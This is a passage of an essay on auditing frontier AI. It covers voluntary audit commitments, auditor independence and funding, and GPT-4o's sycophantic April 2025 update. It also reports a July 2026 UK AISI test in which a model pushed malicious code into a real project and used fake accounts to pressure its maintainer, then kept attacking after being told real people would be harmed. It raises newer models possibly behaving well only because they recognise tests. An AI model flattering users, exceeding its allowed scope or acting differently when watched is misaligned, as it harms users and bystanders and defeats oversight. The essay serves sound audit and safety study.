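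The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so an auditor has grounds to ask about models before release, which METR had argued for since early 2025. But the external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a control can do that and still be too weak. For example, if a company designs a monitor to read 1% of its agents' work, an auditor can complete this check by confirming that it does, without considering whether 1% is enough. Financial auditors test a control's design and its operation separately.

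The Accord says less about the auditor. It requires independence without defining it, and sets no qualifications. It doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets, who chooses or pays the auditor, or what happens if the company refuses a request. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The signatories wrote that the layers will give customers and the public confidence, but people outside the company may see only the announcement that it has hired an auditor.

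The Accord covers follow-up more fully than Local Law 144 does. It requires both the internal team and the board committee to make sure the company corrects problems, which most audit schemes don't. However, it sets no deadline for corrections and doesn't require the external auditor to repeat the test afterwards.

The first deadlines came on 3 December, after officials met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White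 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

The dates allow a company to sign a contract with its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check, and the company writes those standards itself. A sensible auditor would therefore insist on a contract that lets the scope change once the standards exist and lets the auditor criticise the standards as well as the company's compliance with them.

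### Objections from audit firms

Technology auditors quickly noticed the gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the Accord but objected that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope, and then issues a favourable report on them. The Accord's text doesn't clearly rule this out.

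Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), acknowledges a similar interest, since a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Desai's objection can still be right, and anyone can check whether the Accord defines independence. But Desai's interest is a reason to look harder at the proposed remedy, because a firm accredited to check cybersecurity controls may have little idea how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning. Desai concedes part of this, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

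Other critics want enforcement before better definitions. The companies and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The main argument for starting with a voluntary agreement is that it is faster. Congress was at an impasse, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had called an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete. The administration also preferred cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, attributes that preference to the vice president. Without the Accord, there would probably have been no federal audit commitment in September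 2026. Local Law 144 took about 19 months from enactment to enforcement, while the Accord's companies are due to have auditors after three months. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

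The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which they can do faster than a legislature can amend a formula, and the accord's text leaves room for later legislation. This argument is fairly strong for the first year. It weakens if the six companies spend that year working with auditors they chose, on terms that only they and the auditors have seen, because that could set the same kind of precedent as METR's pilot.

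### What the EU, California and New York State require

Three other sets of rules deal with outside assessment of frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York State's RAISE Act, which lawmakers reworked to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

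The Code comes closest to requiring an outside evaluation. A developer that signs its safety chapter commits to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The Code does not define what "appropriate" access for evaluators means. The EU's AI Office has since held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report.

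SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties and to state, for each new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require any outside assessment. A developer could apparently comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

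| Task | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Systemic risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation | The developer describes its own use of outside assessors for catastrophic risk |
| Discovering new harms | No specific duty for the auditor | Evaluations include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | No specific duty for an assessor |
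| Keeping evidence | No rule | The developer keeps its documentation for at least ten years | The developer keeps unredacted versions of published documents for five years |
| Rebuttal | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
| Reporting | To a board committee | Outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, and the public may get a summary | The public learns how far outside evaluators were involved |
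| Remediation | The internal team and the board ensure that problems are fixed | The developer must reduce unacceptable risks | Penalties for failing to follow the developer's own published framework |

The rebuttal row is empty in all three columns because none of these rules gives a developer a set time to object to a finding or requires the auditor to publish an answer. Each developer and auditor will have to agree on these terms by contract. The rules on evidence bind the developer but not the auditor. More rules may follow, since the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers further state and federal bills and industry proposals.

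### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to fill some of the gaps themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has a standard, AEF-1, that lists minimum operating conditions for an independent third-party evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and fill in a checklist that covers matters such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR used the checklist for its report on the four companies, and the nonprofits Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted the standard.

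The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further for embedded assessors. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as the company's highly privileged employees and direct contact with its board. Under its terms, companies could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also want funding to continue after an unflattering report, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. More than 100 people signed, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Many of the others run organisations that do this work.

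The letter's limit on redactions would be a large change from METR's terms in early 2026. It is also much more specific than the Accord, signed 11 days later.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared the AEF-1 standard with the conflict-of-interest policies of scientific journals and found it weaker in several places. The checklist's employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. A METR employee who had recently left OpenAI worked on the report that assessed OpenAI, among others, but the report's checklist didn't mention this. In METR's later assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer to the employment question was still "No".

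AEF-1 is also weak on competitors. It bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, though no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls it. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the American Heart Association's procedures, under which an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

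Some of these gaps are in the checklist more than in the standard. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and a pending job offer from the developer surely is one. But the criticism still matters, because people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding questions about the past four years and about job offers would be an easy fix. The evaluator's dependence on the company for future access is a harder problem, and adding questions to a form would not remove it.

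### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The letter forbids payment that depends on the findings, but not payment by the company. An auditor on a flat fee still knows that the company decides whether to hire it again. Most auditing works this way, including audits of listed companies' accounts and the yearly audits that EU law requires large online platforms to pay for.

Anthropic's position shows that the question is unsettled. The company writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, it had announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million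 a year, enough to buy more than 300 audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest assurance level.

Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, so it may pass a test of financial independence that a small nonprofit would fail. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to large customers. In their letter, published on the same day as the partnership, the evaluators ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

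The best evidence that payment matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

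Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to hide it. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of payment from that of the repeat measurements or the random assignment.

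A similar scheme for frontier AI would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Developers now select their own outside assessors, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Germany's TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for trusted inspectors.

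Two features of the Indian experiment would be hard to copy. First, Gujarat had many qualified auditors, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth. Assigning three or four of them at random achieves little if they all want the same companies to rehire them. Second, pollution can be measured against a legal limit, so a second team can quickly show that the first was wrong. With a frontier developer, a second team can repeat a test of the model, but often not a judgment about how risky the company is. Central payment could still start now, with developers paying into a common fund and someone else choosing the auditor. The six signatories could set this up without waiting for a law, though their 31 December deadline means they will hire their first auditors under the old arrangement.

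## Discovering harms that no test covered: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-paid, independent auditor can still miss a harm that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with real users. OpenAI released it despite doubts from some of its own testers, then withdrew it within days.

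OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second account has enough detail for readers to examine the company's checks one at a time.

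### Why the checks missed it

In the last part of training, OpenAI has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to the chatbot's memory, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably increased sycophancy too, because users sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

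The new model then went through the usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (fixed sets of prompts) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to release |
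| A/B test (a small share of users try the new version) | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

A maths question doesn't show whether a model that knows the right answer would abandon it to please someone. The safety tests mainly covered misuse by malicious users, but the person at risk here was an ordinary user who enjoyed the conversation. The A/B test had the worst flaw. It measured approval, which training had already weighted too heavily, so a more sycophantic model would probably have scored even better.

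OpenAI decided that its hands-on testers' impressions didn't outweigh the good numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. It also wrote that the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a different account. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern never reached the formal test results. An auditor who read only those results would have missed it too, so the evidence an auditor asks for should include informal messages about a release.

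OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. But the late-March version it restored had a similar fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

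### Users in distress

Some signs had appeared a month before the update. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A search for complaints would have missed these emails because they weren't complaints. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

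Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The journalists' tally can show that such crises happen, but not how often they happen or whether the chatbot caused them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Many of them would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so the figures don't measure how many people it harmed. They also don't measure the effect of the April update, because they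 date from after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. If 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The measured rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

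The court cases so far consist mostly of allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Their son had begun talking to it about suicide in March, so the suit concerns more than the update that OpenAI withdrew. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026. In August the judge in those cases was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge let a separate wrongful-death suit go ahead in April but did not rule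 on whether OpenAI was at fault.

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The states' complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so they count as roughly one source rather than eight.

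OpenAI has acknowledged that the April update was sycophantic and that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so an auditor can report both as established. The remaining claims are still useful as leads. For example, if several families describe safeguards that failed after weeks of conversation, the auditor should test conversations of that length.

### Working backwards from a harm

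*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release cover failures that somebody has anticipated. Engineers can anticipate more of them with methods such as fault-tree analysis, in which they start with a bad outcome and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it.

Suppose a user acts on a delusion that ChatGPT has strengthened. The user must have expressed the belief, the chatbot must have endorsed it, and the conversation must have continued uninterrupted. The chatbot might have endorsed the belief because training rewarded approval, or because its memory carried the belief over from earlier chats. Each condition or possible cause suggests a test, and the possibility that training rewarded approval leads directly to a test for sycophancy.

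OpenAI could have identified this hazard without the exercise. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. An auditor could have found the gap in an afternoon by listing every behaviour that the Model Spec discourages and checking which release test covered each one.

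A fault tree can miss less obvious harms because it contains only what its makers can imagine. It also doesn't show how likely each branch is, and it can miss interactions between changes. If OpenAI's engineers had drawn a separate tree for each of the April changes, they might have approved all of them, just as they did when they tested the changes one at a time.

### Incident databases and complaints

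Incident databases record harms that have happened, and sometimes near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms, including from the public. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories and uses language models to sort them. Ojewale and colleagues found that such databases often rely on second-hand reports and may not examine causes in depth.

In April 2025 these databases would have been too slow to stop the release. They might have helped an auditor plan an assessment later that year, once newspapers had reported several crises. But harms that build up slowly, such as dependency, rarely produce a single event that someone can report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that databases probably undercount these harms. It also notes that every record came through a journalist, litigant,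 regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account.

User complaints arrive sooner, and they revealed the April flattery within a weekend. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Complaints are less useful for detecting the most serious cases of flattery, because a person who believes that a chatbot has shown them the secrets of the universe may see no reason to complain.

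Complaint counts are also easy to misread. Suppose 100 million people use chatbot A in a month and 500 complain of harmful advice, while 5 million use chatbot B and 50 complain. A has ten times as many complaints, but B has twice the complaint rate (10 per million users, compared with 5). Suppose also that only one in twenty people harmed by A complained, because A was so agreeable that most never realised the advice was bad. A has then harmed 10,000 people, or 100 per million users. If half the people harmed by B complained, B has harmed 100 people, or 20 per million users. A's rate of harm is five times B's, although its complaint rate is half as high.

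A public incident database doesn't show how many people use a product or what share of those affected speak up. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may mean OpenAI's products are unusually harmful, or just that many people use them and journalists write about them.

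### Asking the people affected

Interviews can fill in some of what complaints leave out. A former user or a relative can describe how a conversation changed over several weeks, what else was going on, and when the chatbot's agreement began to matter. Many of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed thought they needed to work with affected people to find a full range of harms, and expected this to give those people more confidence in the audit. Yet the survey found fewer tools for identifying and working with affected users than for collecting incident reports.

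Several interviewees worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly so that it can say it did. Suppose an auditor chooses all the tests for a chatbot, then invites ten former users to a workshop and thanks them in the report. Nothing they say can change the audit. It would be better to invite them before settling the scope, pay them, and publish each harm they raised alongside what the auditor did about it, so that readers can see whether the consultation had any effect. One interviewee wanted a system to be observed over the long term and the findings used to inform changes to it, which a single workshop can't provide.

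In 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its work on user distress by writing ideal answers, rating responses and advising on the approach. They could judge whether a reply was clinically sound, though pairs of experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But a psychiatrist reading a transcript may not notice what a former user would, such as when the person stopped telling their family about the conversations. Interviews can also miss people, because those still convinced by the chatbot are unlikely to volunteer as its victims.

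### Bounties

A bounty pays outsiders to find faults, which gives people with different experience and skills a reason to look. The best-known bounty for social harms is a contest Twitter ran in 2021 on the algorithm that cropped images in users' feeds. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, had noticed that the algorithm favoured his white face over a Black colleague's, and thousands of users began testing it. Twitter's researchers then confirmed that it tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. One of them, Kyra Yee, later described their study as limited in scope, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

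Twitter (2021) therefore shared the model and the cropping code and invited the public to look for harms beyond those it had found. The contest lasted a week, offered prizes of $500 to $3,500 and attracted about 30 entries. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the algorithm favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely featured people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes. Another researcher tested for class bias with photographs of homes at different income levels, and found that the algorithm favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects (*Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*). Twitter's own tests had already shown the preference for lighter skin, but they covered only race and gender, so they couldn't have revealed the other biases.

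The scoring rules shaped what people looked for. Entries earned extra points if a harm might affect more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, criticised this rule for steering entrants away from small groups such as trans people. The organisers added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

A similar contest before the GPT-4o release would very likely have caught the flattery, since users exposed it in a weekend without being paid. It would probably have missed emotional dependence, which takes longer than a week to develop. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026), but it centres on hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and abuse of accounts. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to harm and have a discrete fix. Someone who reported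 that ChatGPT had become too agreeable might therefore not be paid.

### Flaw reports and safe harbours

People who find a fault outside a contest need somewhere to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so GPT-4o's sycophancy would have counted as a flaw as soon as someone noticed it.

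Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Most asked for the model's name but not for its version or how the person had accessed it. Those details would have mattered in April 2025, when a report that "ChatGPT keeps flattering me" could have referred to the March version or the April one. OpenAI would have needed to know which before choosing a version to restore. Longpre and colleagues built a common form that collects such details and can send one report to several developers and databases, which is useful when a flaw such as sycophancy affects many models. But someone still has to notice the flaw, and filing a report doesn't oblige a developer to fix it.

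Researchers who test a system in ways its terms forbid also risk losing their accounts or being sued, as Facebook's action against advertising researchers in 2021 showed. A safe harbour is a promise, by a developer or in law, not to punish research done in good faith. In a 2025 proposal on third-party flaw disclosure, Longpre and colleagues called for safe harbours alongside standard reports. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to protect auditors too, provided the auditors follow established practices. For sycophancy, this protection matters most to researchers who want to simulate vulnerable users over hundreds of messages, because a developer's abuse filters might block their accounts.

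### What an outside auditor would need to see

Current assessments of frontier models do little of this work. METR's pilot in early 2026 left out the effects of chatbots on their users. Brundage and colleagues propose a wider scope for future audits, which would include these effects and which auditors could adjust as new issues emerge. The incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 don't cover a chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people either. They apply to harm from stolen models, catastrophic risks, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests, which should help detect those problems but not necessarily other harms that the tests don't yet cover.

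To find the next harm that no test covers, an outside auditor would need usage data. For the April update, this means whole conversations from before and after the release, labelled with the model version and chosen by the auditor. The auditor would also need to follow some users over several weeks, since sycophancy may do little damage in a single chat. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so the auditor should sample extra conversations from them. Other useful data include the number of active users, complaints and warnings from staff.

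In a given week, a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company could find far more of them with its automated filters, but a filter detects only the harms that somebody has already defined. An auditor therefore needs filtered conversations to study known harms and a random sample to look for new ones, even though most of the random sample will be ordinary requests, such as for recipes or help with homework.

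The obvious objection to auditors reading users' conversations is privacy. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and few expected an auditor to read them. Removing names may not be enough, because the details of a conversation can identify its author. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same concern about keeping user logs to investigate incidents.

The company already holds these conversations and now searches them for signs of suicide and self-harm, so an audit would add a few readers rather than a new kind of surveillance. Still, every extra reader is another possible leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit the exposure, such as letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Summaries would have worked poorly in April 2025.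 For example, "The user described a business idea and the assistant was encouraging" accurately summarises the cereal cafe exchange but leaves out what was wrong with it.

Users could also donate their conversations, as people have done for audits of YouTube and Facebook. That solves the problem of consent, but the sample then includes only volunteers. The best compromise for finding unlisted harms seems to be for auditors to read a small random sample on the premises, with names removed, and take away only counts and paraphrases. Users could opt out, as long as the auditor reports how many did, because the people with the most private conversations may also be the ones in the most trouble.

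## Keeping evidence: the UK AI Security Institute's test incident of July 2026

When an auditor reports a harm, other people need to be able to check the finding, sometimes months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, had to make such a check possible for one of its own tests. In July 2026 it was measuring how well frontier models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems and found that some of the models had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The team contained the incident within about an hour, and the institute disclosed it a week later in its *Incident Report*.

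The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The only other model to do so was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one run. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

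Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In August, UK AISI wrote that it couldn't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour. AISI's consists of a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and the underlying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

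### Two investigations of the same transcripts

The transcript of an agent's run contains its instructions, its reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the July transcripts in full, while a larger group worked from copies without the sensitive details. Järviniemi and colleagues used the full versions and concentrated on the most serious run. Anthropic analysed that run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task. Anthropic also knows how it trained the model, which is information AISI doesn't have.

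Neither investigator is neutral. AISI built the test that let the models reach real people, so it benefits if readers blame the models, and Anthropic has the opposite interest. So AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Stored transcripts also let people search for cases that nobody noticed at the time. After the incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 transcripts from its past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar scan of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

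Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that needed a closer look, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as severe. The January transcript had been in storage for months. With an accurate list of which tests had internet access, Anthropic would probably have found it in July, so a record needs a good index as well as complete files.

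### Restarting the run before the attack

A transcript shows what the model did in one run. To find out why it attacked, AISI restarted the run from just before the attack and changed the information the model had. It could do this because a long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access replied to the model's commands.

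The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for real people. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the task had never mentioned it, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran each of ten models 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, 25 times with four, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. At the same starting point, they also asked each model directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

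With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It made no difference to what the model did. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 runs out of 25. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in three of 25. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

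Samples of 25 are small, but large enough to show that the attack rate in the first result was high. If the true rate were below about 89%, a score of 25 out of 25 would occur less than 5% of the time. The score of 3 out of 25 is much less precise and is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case but not the only one. Of the seven models in the main comparison, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

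Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument for the claim that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects contain such a file. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026. The invalid arguments became more frequent as the attack went on. A second model, which saw only the results of Mythos 5's commands, judged that in 18 of 25 runs those results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

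The argument for motivated reasoning relies partly on all the invalid arguments pointing the same way. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easy to overlook. The researchers also based their list on errors they had already seen, so a model that made unfamiliar errors would have scored better. The strongest evidence is the attacks that continued after 16 clarifications, which don't depend on the list. They show that better information would not have stopped Mythos 5, but not what it believed in July, when it had less information and a summary full of misleading words.

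### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a permitted target and an opportunity to attack someone else. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

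Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models they compared and that newer Claude models did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. In AISI's broader test, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this far more often.

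Both explanations could be partly right, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to separate them. A test that the newer models don't recognise would help, as would training records that show what Anthropic changed between Mythos 5 and its successors. Only Anthropic has those records, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that without them their evidence about causes is relatively indirect.

### What 300 clean runs can show

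AISI ran Opus 5.5 through the broader test 300 times and saw no attempt to deliver malicious code. The true rate could still be about 1%. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

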